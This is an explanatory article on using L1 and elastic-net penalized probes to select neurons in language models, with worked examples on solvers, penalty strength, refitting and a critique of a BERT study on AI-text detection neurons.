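# Lasso and elastic-net probes for selecting neurons in language models

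## What is a penalized probe, and what does it mean to select neurons with one?

A language model is a neural network that computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment it processes. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on those numbers, after the model has been trained, to find out whether they encode some property of the text, such as part of speech or sentiment. A penalized probe is trained with an added penalty on the size of the classifier's weights. With a suitable penalty, most of the weights end up at or near zero, and researchers report the few neurons that keep sizeable weights as the ones that encode the property.

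Saying that the chosen neurons "carry" a property can mean that they predict it, that they are the only neurons that predict it, or that the network uses them to produce its output. Training a probe tests whether they predict the property. It does little to show whether other neurons would have predicted it as well, and because it doesn't change the network's computation, it doesn't test whether the network uses the chosen neurons.

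### Verb or not

To tell verbs from other words, for example, a researcher runs thousands of sentences through a frozen language model, one whose parameters no longer change. For each word, the researcher records a vector x of d activations, one per neuron, and a label y that is 1 for a verb and 0 for anything else. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues did nearly the same with translation models in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2019), using 20,000 sentences and labels from standard automatic taggers.

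The probe is a logistic regression. It has a weight w_j for each neuron and a constant b, and it turns the weighted sum of the activations into a probability that the word is a verb:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

A neuron with weight zero has no effect on the prediction. A large positive weight means that high activation is evidence for "verb", and a large negative weight means that it is evidence against "verb", which is just as informative. Training adjusts w and b to make the logistic loss small. The loss is −log p for a verb and −log(1 − p) for a non-verb, so it is about 0.11 for a verb that gets probability 0.9 and about 2.3 for a verb that gets 0.1.

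"Neuron" has two meanings in this literature. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) use it for any coordinate of a layer's output. They looked for neurons that separate machine-written from human text in BERT, an older and fairly small language model with 12 layers of 768 coordinates, or 9,216 neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) reserve the word for units inside a model's feed-forward blocks, the parts that process each position in the text separately. They read those units just after the nonlinearity because it acts on each unit by itself, which gives single units a fair chance of being meaningful. Nothing comparable favors single coordinates of a layer's output, so a property could just as well lie along a direction that mixes hundreds of them. Blicharz and Grunwald reply that earlier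 work did find signal in individual output coordinates of BERT. The arithmetic of the probe is the same in both cases, but a short list of neurons is more surprising, and perhaps more fragile, when the neurons are output coordinates.

### Why the plain weights are a poor guide

Ranking neurons by the size of their weights can misidentify the verb neurons, and one reason is that neurons differ in scale. Suppose neuron A varies between −10 and 10 and neuron B between −0.1 and 0.1, and both track verbs equally well. B then needs a weight a hundred times larger than A's to have the same effect, so it ranks higher only because of its scale. The usual remedy is to standardize the activations by subtracting each neuron's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training examples, so that every neuron has mean 0 and variance 1 on those examples. Standardizing matters even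 more when the probe penalizes large weights, because without it B would incur a larger penalty than A for the same effect.

Redundancy is harder to remove. If neurons 1 and 2 have identical activations, the weight pairs (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) give the same prediction for every word, since only their sum matters. Yet (5, −3) gives neuron 1 a large weight, and (2, 0) makes neuron 2 look useless. Exact copies are rare in real networks, but the same ambiguity arises whenever neurons outnumber examples. Blicharz and Grunwald fitted each probe to 6,000 texts with 9,216 neurons, so the weights can move in at least 3,216 independent directions without changing any prediction on the training texts. With that many neurons, some weighting will usually separate the two classes perfectly. There is then no best unpenalized solution, because doubling every weight always lowers the loss.

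### The penalties, and the setting called C

A penalized probe minimizes the average loss plus a cost on the weights:

(1/n) Σ loss + λ1‖w‖₁ + (λ2/2)‖w‖₂²

Here n is the number of training examples, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖w‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights. The constant b is normally not penalized. The penalty is pure L1, or lasso, when λ2 = 0; pure L2, or ridge, when λ1 = 0; and elastic net when both are above zero. Of the equivalent pairs above, (5, −3) has an L1 penalty of 8λ1, compared with 2λ1 for (1, 1), and a sum of squares of 34, compared with 2, so either penalty rules it out. L1 can set a weak neuron's weight to exactly zero, while L2 only makes it smaller.

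Papers and software scale these terms differently, so a penalty strength is nearly meaningless without its convention. The Python library scikit-learn, which many of these studies use, has a setting C that multiplies the summed loss instead of the penalty. According to its user guide, *Linear Models*, this is equivalent to adding the penalty divided by C·n to the average loss (if the examples have unequal weights, n becomes the sum of those weights). So for a pure L1 probe λ1 = 1/(C·n), and a smaller C means a stronger penalty. For the elastic net, a second setting, l1_ratio, written ρ below, splits the strength between the L1 and L2 parts. Dalvi and colleagues instead use a summed loss with no factor of ½. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which probes for the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, uses an average loss, also without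 the ½.

| Source | Objective as written | λ1 | λ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | average loss + (ρ‖w‖₁ + ((1 − ρ)/2)‖w‖₂²) / (C·n) | ρ/(C·n) | (1 − ρ)/(C·n) |
| Dalvi and colleagues | summed loss + a‖w‖₁ + b‖w‖₂² | a/n | 2b/n |
| *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* | average loss + α‖w‖₂² | 0 | 2α |

Blicharz and Grunwald set C = 0.005. With 6,000 training texts, that gives λ1 = 1/(0.005 × 6,000), or about 0.033. (Their appendix prints a penalty half that size, but they fitted the probes with scikit-learn, whose documented formula gives 0.033.) The library's default, C = 1.0, would have given about 0.00017, a penalty 200 times weaker. Because λ1 also depends on n, the same C gives a different penalty on a dataset of a different size. When Blicharz and Grunwald kept C at 0.005 but cut the sample to 500 texts, λ1 rose to at least 0.4 and the probes kept no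 neurons.

Software defaults can also mislead readers of methods sections. Scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* reference page lists an L2 penalty with C = 1.0 as the default, so a "plain" logistic regression in that library is usually a ridge probe. Turning the penalty off requires setting C to infinity. Only the saga solver fits the elastic net. The liblinear solver, a common choice for L1 probes, has what the user guide calls a "bad" behaviour of penalizing the constant b along with the weights.

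### Two different things called selection

Suppose a trained verb probe has the weights 0.9, −0.6, 0.02, 0 and 0. One way to select neurons is to keep every neuron with a non-zero weight, which gives three. The other is to rank the neurons by absolute weight and keep only those at the top. Keeping the top two drops the neuron with weight 0.02, which contributes little to the probe's output.

Papers use "selected" both for neurons with non-zero weights and for neurons ranked highly by weight, and the number kept, k, depends on different things in each case. If selection means non-zero weights, λ1 and the data determine k, so the analyst controls it only indirectly. Blicharz and Grunwald's L1 probes, for example, kept between 58 and 85 neurons on average, depending on which text generator the probe had to detect. They then required a non-zero weight in at least 12 of 15 repeated fits, which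 left 45 to 62. If selection means a ranking, the analyst chooses k or a rule that fixes it. Dalvi and colleagues' method, linguistic correlation analysis, keeps the top-ranked neurons that together make up a chosen share of the total absolute weight. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) ranks neurons by absolute weight under lasso, ridge and elastic-net probes and compares the top 10, 30 or 50. The comparison can include ridge probes, which set no weights to zero, because a ranking doesn't require zeros.

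Many studies then refit by training a second probe on the chosen neurons alone. This measures how well those neurons predict the property without the rest. In Blicharz and Grunwald's study, a probe on the stable neurons reached 86.5 to 97.2% accuracy, compared with 90.5 to 98.8% for a probe on all 9,216. That is good evidence that the chosen neurons predict the property, but the refit doesn't test the other 9,150 or so.

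### From the lasso to the sentiment neuron

*Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) proposed the lasso to make regression models more accurate and easier to interpret. Ridge regression was stable but kept every predictor. Choosing the best subset of predictors gave short models, but a small change in the data could produce a very different subset. The lasso was meant to combine some of ridge regression's stability with the short models of subset selection, and the paper also extends it to logistic regression. One of the paper's simulations is relevant to selecting neurons. Each dataset had 20 observations and eight predictors, three of which affected the outcome. The lasso selected all three 95.5% of the time, but it selected exactly those three, with no irrelevant predictors, only 2.5% of the time.

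Zou and Hastie (2005) wrote *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* with gene data in mind, where there are thousands of genes and often fewer than 100 samples. Genes in one biological pathway tend to rise and fall together, and the lasso tends to keep one of them and drop the others. The elastic net adds an L2 term to the lasso's L1 term, which lets correlated predictors enter the model as a group. A layer of a language model also has many correlated neurons, so Dalvi and colleagues chose the elastic net for their probes.

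The result that made single neurons famous came from a probe whose L1 penalty was chosen for another reason. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next byte of text. (A unit here is a coordinate of the network's cell state, the memory it carries along the text.) They then trained logistic regressions on the final state to classify reviews as positive or negative, using L1 instead of the usual L2 because it did better with very few labelled examples. This hinted that most units were irrelevant to the task. OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), reports that the L1 model "used surprisingly few of the learned units". The researchers looked at how much each unit contributed and found one that stood out. A threshold on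 that unit alone classified 92.30% of the IMDB film reviews correctly, against 92.88% for a classifier on all 4,096.

The penalty identified the unit, and a separate test established its accuracy. The unit predicts sentiment very well for a single number, but Radford and colleagues overreached when they suggested that it held almost everything the network retained about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, retrained the classifier without the unit. On IMDB it scored 91.77%, compared with 92.28% for all units and 91.46% for the sentiment unit alone, so the other 4,095 units together did slightly better than the sentiment unit. The gap was wider on the shorter reviews of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, at 91.87% without the unit and 88.52% with only the unit. They also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons, and most of these sets beat the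 sentiment unit.

A classification score cannot show whether the network uses the unit, but Radford and colleagues had other evidence that it does. When they fixed the unit at +1 or −1 and had the network generate reviews, the text was mostly positive at +1 and mostly negative at −1, though the negative samples still contained some favourable sentences.

### What people want the short lists for

Researchers most often use the selected neurons for inspection. A person can't study 9,216 neurons by hand but can look at ten. Gurnee and colleagues inspected their best candidates by recording where each one fired across large bodies of text. A list can be useful for this purpose even if it is incomplete.

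A second use is monitoring, which requires only that predictions hold up on new data. Blicharz and Grunwald selected 91 to 125 neurons using text from some families of generators, then tested them on a family they had left out. Accuracy was 76.3 to 93.7%, compared with 88.6 to 99.7% for a probe on all the neurons. Whether the lower accuracy is acceptable in exchange for reading only about 1% of the activations depends on the setting.

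Editing a model also requires that the neurons affect what the network does. Dalvi and colleagues hoped to control bias through neurons tied to gender or politeness. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes changing selected neurons to shift the sentiment of generated text. It selects those neurons with XGBoost, a tree-based method. It also trains L1 probes, at C = 1.0, but only to help choose a layer, and it uses the penalty to limit overfitting. A paper that reports an L1 penalty may therefore not have used it to select neurons.

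Removing a property is the most demanding edit because the list of selected neurons must include every neuron that carries the property. When Blicharz and Grunwald replaced the activations of their selected neurons with average values, a probe using all 9,216 neurons lost at most 0.11 percentage points of accuracy for five of the six generators.

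## How does an L1 penalty set weights to exactly zero?

The L1 and L2 penalties both grow with the size of a weight, but they behave differently near zero. Moving a weight from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.01λ1 to the L1 penalty and only 0.00005λ2 to the L2 penalty. For even smaller moves, the increase in the L2 penalty becomes negligible next to the change in the loss, while the increase in the L1 penalty stays proportional to it. A slightly helpful neuron therefore always gets a little weight under L2 but may get none under L1.

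### The condition for staying at zero

Let g_j be the gradient of the average loss for weight w_j, meaning the rate at which the loss rises as w_j increases. Suppose w_j is 0 and we change it by a small amount t. The loss changes by about g_j·t, and the penalty rises by λ1|t|. If t has the better of its two possible signs, the loss falls by |g_j|·|t|, so the move pays only when |g_j| is larger than λ1. The objective is convex, so if no small move helps, no large one does either. At the minimum, every neuron therefore satisfies one of two conditions:

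- if w_j = 0, then |g_j| ≤ λ1
- if w_j ≠ 0, then g_j = −λ1·sign(w_j)

*Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (Bach, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) derives this with subgradients. The function |w| has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1, and the subgradient can take any value in between. A weight can therefore stay at zero even when the gradient of the loss is nonzero. A pure L2 penalty has no kink because it squares the weights. Its condition is g_j = −λ2·w_j, which holds at w_j = 0 only if the gradient is exactly zero, and that almost never happens with real data.

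For a logistic probe the gradient has a simple form:

g_j = −(1/n) Σ (y_i − p_i)·x_ij

Here y_i is the label of example i, p_i is the probe's probability and x_ij is the activation of neuron j. With standardized activations, this is the negative of the covariance between the neuron and the probe's errors. An informative neuron can therefore get a zero weight if it adds too little to the neurons already in the probe.

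When all weights are zero and the classes are balanced, every p_i is 0.5, and the size of the gradient for a neuron's weight is a quarter of the gap between the neuron's two class averages. At the λ1 of about 0.033 that Blicharz and Grunwald used, a weight in such a probe can move away from zero only if the neuron's average activation differs between machine-written and human text by more than 0.13 standard deviations. Their stronger penalty at 500 texts raised this threshold to at least 1.6 standard deviations, so those probes kept no neurons.

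Software can also use the condition before fitting the model, to discard variables whose weights are certain to be zero at the solution. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (Lu, 2026) covers these "safe" screening rules.

### Soft-thresholding, with three neurons

In one special case the solution is a formula. Take a squared loss, half the average squared error, and standardized neurons that are uncorrelated with one another. The problem then splits into a separate problem for each neuron. If û is the weight the neuron would get without a penalty, the L1 probe minimizes ½(w − û)² + λ1|w|, and the answer is

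w = sign(û)·max(|û| − λ1, 0)

This rule, called soft-thresholding, moves every weight toward zero by λ1 and stops at zero. Ridge instead minimizes ½(w − û)² + (λ2/2)w², which gives w = û/(1 + λ2), so w is zero only when û is already zero.

| Neuron | No penalty | L1, λ1 = 0.10 | L1, λ1 = 0.25 | Ridge, λ2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |

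At λ1 = 0.10, neuron 3 gets a weight of zero. Its full weight of 0.05 would lower the loss by 0.00125 but raise the penalty by 0.005. Smaller weights would also raise the penalty more than they lower the loss, because the loss gradient at zero has size 0.05, half of λ1. Neuron 2 gets a weight of 0.10, where the remaining loss gradient is the same size as λ1.

Textbooks usually explain the zeros geometrically. Penalizing the weights is equivalent to limiting their size, so for each λ1, some limit on the sum of absolute weights gives the same solution. With two weights, the points within an L1 limit form a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, where one weight is zero, and the points within an L2 limit form a disc. In the uncorrelated case, the solution is the allowed point closest to the unpenalized weights.

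If neurons 1 and 3 have unpenalized weights (0.50, 0.05) and the L1 budget is 0.40, the closest point of the diamond is its corner at (0.40, 0), so neuron 3's weight becomes zero. The closest point of a disc with radius 0.40 is about (0.398, 0.040), where both weights are nonzero. A wedge of starting points has that corner of the diamond as its closest point, whereas the disc gives neuron 3 a weight of zero only if its unpenalized weight was zero. With correlated neurons, the loss has elliptical contours instead of circular ones, but solutions still tend to fall at the corners.

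### Solvers that reach zero

Real activations are correlated, and probes usually use the logistic loss, so software must find the weights iteratively. Coordinate descent updates one weight at a time while holding the others fixed. *Extending Occam's inversion with lasso fusion, overcomplete dictionaries, and isotropic total variation* (2026) describes the update for squared loss. The solver subtracts the predictions of all the other variables from the target, finds the best unpenalized weight for what remains, and soft-thresholds that weight. It cycles through the variables until the weights stop changing.

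Suppose two standardized neurons have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and covariances of 0.50 and 0.28 with the target, and λ1 is 0.10. Starting with both weights at zero, the solver gives neuron 1 a weight of 0.40. That accounts for 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 of neuron 2's covariance with the target, leaving 0.08. Because 0.08 is less than λ1, neuron 2 gets a weight of zero. The next pass changes neither weight, so the solver stops. Without neuron 1 in the probe, neuron 2 would have received a weight of 0.18.

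With the logistic loss, even the one-weight problem has no closed-form solution. Solvers replace the loss with a quadratic approximation, soft-threshold, and then check how far to move. Coordinate descent can get stuck on functions with kinks, but Bach and colleagues explain that it converges here because the L1 penalty is a sum of terms that each involve only one weight. They also warn that strong correlations between inputs slow it down, a practical concern with language-model activations. Blicharz and Grunwald made their selections with Liblinear, a solver of this type.

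The proximal gradient method updates all the weights together. It takes a gradient step on the loss alone, with step size s, then soft-thresholds every weight by s·λ1. For the three neurons in the table, with λ1 = 0.10 and s = 0.5, the gradient step from zero gives 0.25, 0.10 and 0.025. Soft-thresholding by 0.05 turns these into 0.20, 0.05 and 0. The second round gives 0.30, 0.075 and 0, and the weights approach 0.40, 0.10 and 0. Neuron 3's weight is exactly zero from the first round onward. Coordinate descent uses the same thresholding operation, as the tutorial *KKT Conditions, First-Order and Second-Order Optimization, and Distributed Optimization* (2021) notes.

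### Solvers that only come close

Many researchers train probes like any neural network, by adding λ1‖w‖₁ to the loss and running gradient descent or Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight and uses momentum from earlier steps. This minimizes the right objective but rarely sets weights to exactly zero.

With λ1 = 0.10 and a step size of 0.1, the combined gradient pushes neuron 3's weight down by about 0.005 per step when the weight is slightly positive, and up by about 0.015 when it is slightly negative. Starting from 0.002, the weight goes to −0.003, 0.012, 0.006, 0.0003 and −0.005, and it keeps crossing zero. Smaller steps make it cross by less but don't stop the crossing. Langford, Li and Zhang (2008), in *Sparse Online Learning via Truncated Gradient*, point out that each update adds two floating-point numbers, and very few pairs sum to exactly zero. They instead shrank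 the weight after the gradient step and stopped it at zero, which in its simplest form is soft-thresholding again.

*CAST* (2025), a paper on pruning language models, describes how Adam's momentum makes weights oscillate around zero. The L1 push should reverse as soon as a weight crosses zero, but the accumulated momentum keeps the weight moving in the same direction.

NeuroX, a toolkit that implements linguistic correlation analysis, trains its probes with Adam, by default for 10 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001. A count of non-zero weights in these probes would therefore probably include nearly every neuron. Rankings by absolute weight are affected much less, because a weight that hovers around 0.001 still ranks near the bottom.

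Soft-thresholding can still fail to produce exact zeros if the solver estimates gradients from small batches of examples. A weight at zero stays there only if the gradient on that batch is no larger than λ1, and noise can push the gradient above λ1 even when the gradient on the full dataset is below it. *Make ℓ1 Regularization Effective in Training Sparse CNN* (2018), which studied image networks, found one soft-thresholding method much better at producing zeros than another. The better method uses the average of all past gradients, which reduces the noise. *A General Family of Stochastic Proximal Gradient Methods for Deep Learning* (2020) compared two proximal solvers with Adam-style step sizes on a simulated lasso problem with 100 samples and 500 predictors, ten of which affected the outcome. When both solvers started from random weights, one failed to reach exact zeros.

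A reported k therefore depends on the solver, when it stopped, and any cutoff below which the analyst treats a weight as zero. A cutoff of 0.001 would drop neuron 3 at one step of the sequence above and keep it at the next. To check the optimality condition, the analyst can set the doubtful weights to zero, re-solve for the others, and see whether the gradients for the removed neurons stay within λ1. Another check is the duality gap, an upper limit on how far the objective is from its minimum. Bach and colleagues prefer to stop the solver based on this gap rather than when the weights change little.

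### Shrunken weights and the refit

Soft-thresholding also distorts the relative sizes of the weights that stay nonzero. At λ1 = 0.10, neuron 1 loses a fifth of its weight and neuron 2 loses half, so neuron 1's weight goes from 2.5 times neuron 2's to four times. Neuron 1's share of the total absolute weight rises from 67% to 80%. Ridge shrinks all three weights by the same factor in this example, so their shares stay the same. Using L1 weights to measure how much each neuron matters will therefore underrate the neurons with smaller nonzero weights.

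Lowering λ1 reduces the distortion but selects more neurons, so a single setting can't give both a short list and accurate weights. Many studies therefore select neurons with L1 and then refit the weights. In the example, an unpenalized refit on neurons 1 and 2 restores 0.50 and 0.20. Most studies keep a mild L2 penalty in the refit, in case the selected neurons separate the classes perfectly. Blicharz and Grunwald, for example, used scikit-learn's default strength for their L2 probes.

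They also tested how much retraining the weights can help. In one test they retrained a probe on the stable neurons alone. In the other they kept the L2 probe trained on all 9,216 neurons and replaced every activation outside the stable set with its average, so both tests used the same neurons with different weights. Retraining gained between 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points for three of the text generators (GPT-4, Mistral and LLaMA) and between 3.6 and 4.7 for the other three. The old weights came from a ridge probe, so the gain doesn't measure L1 shrinkage, but it does show that weights fitted alongside thousands of other neurons can work poorly for a small set.

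A refit can't change which neurons were selected. Neuron 3 stays out, and so does any neuron that L1 dropped because a correlated one was already in. Good accuracy after a refit also doesn't show that the selection was good. Fan and colleagues trained unpenalized classifiers to recognize parts of speech from small sets of BERT neurons. Average accuracy was 0.93 with 30 neurons chosen by a lasso probe and 0.81 with 30 random neurons. With 100 neurons, the figures were 0.96 and 0.92. The selection is better judged by its margin over random sets of the same size, which shrinks quickly as the number of neurons grows.

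The accuracy also has to be measured on examples that weren't used to select the neurons. Suppose all 9,216 neurons were independent noise and we had 500 labelled texts. The neuron most correlated with the labels would typically still have a correlation of about 0.18. A probe refitted on several dozen of the most correlated neurons would score well above chance on those 500 texts, but at chance on new ones. Holding test texts out of the refit doesn't help if they were already used to choose the neurons.

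Blicharz and Grunwald write that refitting "provides unbiased accuracy estimates", but an unbiased estimate requires test data that played no part in selecting neurons or fitting weights. They chose the stable neurons from 15 fits, using five-fold cross-validation with three random seeds, so each text was in the training data for 12 of the fits. Every text used to test their probe on the stable neurons had therefore helped to choose those neurons. The resulting bias is probably small. With 6,000 texts, the largest gradient among 9,216 noise neurons would be about 0.026 when all the weights are zero. That is below their λ1 of 0.033, so few neurons are likely to have been selected by luck alone. They also tested on unseen families of generators, which kept the test family's machine-written texts out of the selection. Accuracy was lower there, but the task is also harder, so the drop can't be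 attributed to selection bias.

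## How does the strength of the penalty control the number of neurons kept?

With a strong enough penalty, a probe keeps no neurons. As λ1 falls, neurons enter one or a few at a time. Statisticians call this sequence of solutions the regularization path, and setting λ1 picks one point on it. Computing many points takes little computation with warm starts, where the solver begins each fit from a solution it has already found for a nearby penalty. Koh, Kim and Boyd (2007) approximated the whole path this way in *An Interior-Point Method for Large-Scale L1-Regularized Logistic Regression*.

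### Where the first neuron enters

A weight leaves zero only when its gradient is larger than λ1. At the start of the path, with balanced classes, the error y − p is 0.5 for every positive example and −0.5 for every negative one. Let m₁ and m₀ be a neuron's average activation in the two classes. Each class has n/2 examples, so

g = −(1/n)·[(n/2)·0.5·m₁ − (n/2)·0.5·m₀] = −(m₁ − m₀)/4

The first neuron to enter the probe is therefore the one with the largest difference between class averages. If that difference has size D, the neuron enters when λ1 falls below D/4. Since λ1 = 1/(C·n), this happens when C·n rises above 4/D. For example, with D = 1 and 6,000 texts, the probe keeps no neurons until C exceeds about 0.00067.

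When the neurons are standardized and the classes are balanced, the difference between class averages is twice the neuron's correlation with the label, so D can't be larger than 2. The probe therefore keeps no neurons from any such dataset if C·n is 2 or less.

When the classes are unbalanced, the penalty must be weaker before the first neuron enters. If a share π of the examples is positive, the factor of 1/4 in the formula becomes π(1 − π). For a label that applies to one word in ten, this factor is 0.09, so a neuron with the same difference between class averages enters only when the penalty is about a third as strong. The same C can therefore select fewer neurons for a rare part of speech than for a common one, even if single neurons separate both equally well.

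The scikit-learn function *l1_min_c* returns the value of C above which an L1-penalized classifier must have at least one nonzero weight. It assumes a squared hinge loss by default, so a logistic probe needs `loss="log"`. The returned value doesn't apply if the analyst has weighted the classes.

Only the first entry depends on the class averages alone, because the probe's errors change once a neuron is in.

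### Why k can also fall

Lowering λ1 relaxes the condition for every neuron, so k usually rises. But the neurons that enter can make an earlier one redundant, which then drops out. This can happen with three standardized neurons and the squared loss. Neurons 2 and 3 are uncorrelated with each other, and each has a covariance of 0.50 with the target. Neuron 1 is roughly a blend of the two, with a correlation of 0.6 with each of them and a covariance of 0.55 with the target.

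| λ1 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 3 |

As λ1 decreases, neuron 1 enters first because it is the best single predictor. Neurons 2 and 3 enter together at λ1 = 0.425, and as their weights grow, they account for more of what neuron 1 was predicting. Neuron 1's weight reaches zero at λ1 = 0.25. Below about 0.023, it takes a negative weight, which slightly corrects the prediction from the other two.

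The neurons kept under a stronger penalty are therefore not always a subset of those kept under a weaker one. For example, the one neuron kept at λ1 = 0.50 is not among the two kept at 0.20. An analyst who wants a shorter list gets different neurons depending on whether they strengthen the penalty or cut the lowest-ranked neurons from a longer list. In large probes, so many neurons enter as the penalty weakens that the occasional exit is barely noticeable in k.

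### Rescaling a neuron

If every activation of a neuron doubles, the difference between its class averages doubles too, and so does its gradient. The neuron can then enter the probe at twice the λ1. Fitting a probe to raw activations is equivalent to standardizing them first and penalizing each neuron's weight by λ1 divided by that neuron's standard deviation.

Suppose λ1 is 0.033. One neuron has a standard deviation of 0.5, and its class averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations. Another has a standard deviation of 5 and a difference of only 0.05 standard deviations. On standardized activations, their starting gradients are 0.05 and 0.0125, so only the first, more informative neuron could enter the probe. On raw activations, the gradients are 0.025 and 0.0625, so only the second could. This matters in practice because transformers tend to have a few output coordinates with far larger activations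 than the rest.

Standardizing gives a neuron that barely varies the same chance of being selected as one that varies a lot, although the second may have more effect on later layers. This is reasonable for finding neurons that predict a property, but it has no special justification for finding neurons that the network uses.

### Why cross-validated accuracy favors long lists

The standard way to set the penalty is cross-validation, which means fitting the probe at many values of λ1 and keeping the value that best predicts held-out examples. This tends to give too weak a penalty for choosing neurons, because the L1 penalty shrinks the weights of relevant neurons as well as excluding irrelevant ones. Lowering λ1 gives some irrelevant neurons tiny weights, which reduces accuracy only slightly, but it also restores weight to the relevant neurons, which can improve accuracy a lot.

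To estimate the size of the effect, suppose there are 1,010 uncorrelated, standardized neurons, of which ten have large true weights and 1,000 are irrelevant. Because the sample is finite, each unpenalized weight differs from its true value by a random error, which we assume is normally distributed with standard deviation τ. Under the squared loss, the L1 probe soft-thresholds these weights. Each relevant neuron adds τ² + λ1² to the expected prediction error. An irrelevant neuron adds nothing if its random error is smaller than λ1 in magnitude, and otherwise adds the square of the excess.

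The total error is smallest when λ1 is about 1.95τ. At that penalty, the best-predicting probe keeps roughly 61 neurons, of which ten are relevant and about 51 are irrelevant. Raising λ1 to 3.3τ would reduce the irrelevant neurons to about one but nearly double the error, from 61τ² to 119τ².

Refitting the neurons selected by L1 without a penalty reverses the preference. The shorter list then has an error of about 22τ² and the longer one about 294τ², because the penalty no longer shrinks the random weights of the irrelevant neurons. So it is better to cross-validate the whole procedure, including the refit, than the L1 probe alone. Another common remedy is to use the strongest penalty whose accuracy is within one standard error of the best. Accuracy often hardly changes over a wide range of λ1, so which value in that range scores best is partly luck.

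This matters when someone interprets the longer list as the set of neurons that carry the property, but it doesn't make the list worse for prediction with the L1 probe itself.

### A sweep over penalties and sample sizes

Blicharz and Grunwald chose their penalty based on how reproducible the selected sets of neurons were, and their tests show how k depends on C and the sample size. Their texts came from RAID, a benchmark of human and machine writing. For each of six text generators, they drew 7,500 texts, half of them human, from six sources such as news, Reddit posts and books. The generators had worked from these human texts, so the two classes cover similar subjects. The researchers ran each text, truncated to 512 tokens, through BERT and recorded the activations at the [CLS] token, which opens every BERT input, in all 12 layers.

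Before the main experiments, they fitted L1 probes with six values of C, from 0.001 to 0.05, and six sample sizes N, from 500 to 7,500. They repeated each combination on 15 random draws and compared the sets of selected neurons in pairs. The table shows some of the GPT-4 results, arranged by the product C·N. Each cell gives the average k, with the average Jaccard overlap between draws in brackets, and a dash marks a combination outside the sweep.

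| C·N | λ1 | N = 500 | N = 1,000 | N = 2,000 | N = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 9 (0.31) | 9 (0.43) | – | 8 (0.69) |
| 10 | 0.10 | 29 (0.25) | 29 (0.36) | 29 (0.51) | 28 (0.69) |
| 25 | 0.04 | 57 (0.21) | – | – | 65 (0.68) |
| 50 | 0.02 | – | 88 (0.28) | – | 97 (0.60) |
| 100 | 0.01 | – | – | 134 (0.31) | 143 (0.51) |

Within a row, k hardly changes, although N varies up to tenfold. At a product of 10, the probes kept 28 or 29 neurons at every sample size. For the other five generators, they kept between 19 and 30 at the same product. At weaker penalties, k varies more within a row, and the probes kept somewhat more neurons on the larger GPT-4 samples.

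The product of C and the number of training texts also predicts how many neurons the main fits kept. Those fits used 6,000 training texts at C = 0.005, a product of 30, and kept 74 neurons on average for GPT-4. This is between the 65 and 80 neurons kept in the sweep at products of 25 and 37.5. For the other five generators, the number kept in the main fits was also between the sweep's numbers at those two products.

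#### The empty probes

With C = 0.005 and N = 500, the product is 2.5, so a neuron needs a difference of 4/2.5 = 1.6 standard deviations to enter, equivalent to a correlation of 0.8 with the label. If activations are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, such a neuron would classify about 91% of the texts correctly by itself.

The GPT-4 results show how far BERT's neurons are from this. At a product of 3.5, the average k rounds to zero but the average overlap is 0.867, with two empty sets counted as overlapping perfectly. If 14 of the 15 draws were empty, 91 of the 105 pairs would have an overlap of 1 and the rest 0, for an average of 0.867. So the first neuron enters at a product of roughly 3.5 or slightly above, and the largest difference between class averages is about 1.1 standard deviations. Under the same assumptions, that neuron alone would classify about three-quarters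 of the texts correctly. Text from Cohere's model, which was the hardest to detect, still gave empty probes at a product of 4.

#### More data at the same C

At C = 0.005, the number of GPT-4 neurons rises from 0 at 500 texts to 9, 29, 51, 65 and finally 80 at 7,500. Most of this growth comes from λ1, which falls by a factor of 15 over the same range. Reading the sweep at a fixed C is therefore misleading, because the weaker penalty can be mistaken for an effect of more data.

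Changing both C and the number of texts can cause the same confusion. To test whether neurons transfer to new generators, Blicharz and Grunwald pooled texts from many generators and lowered C to 0.001, which they describe as tighter regularization. But the pools included up to 5,000 texts from each of 7 to 10 generators, or as many as 35,000 to 50,000 texts in total. At those sizes, λ1 would have been between 0.02 and 0.036, compared with 0.033 in the main experiments, so the penalty would have been about the same or weaker. The smallest pool gave the shortest list of stable neurons (91), and the largest gave the longest (125).

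With C fixed, the penalty also becomes less effective at excluding neurons that look predictive only by chance as the sample grows. If all 9,216 neurons were pure noise, the largest gradient at the start of the path, where every weight is zero, would be about 2/√n. At C = 0.005, λ1 is 200/n, which falls faster. The two are equal at 10,000 texts, and with more texts than that, a pure-noise neuron could enter the probe. To keep the same protection at every sample size, an analyst should make λ1 proportional to 1/√n, which means lowering C as the sample grows.

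#### What the overlap measures

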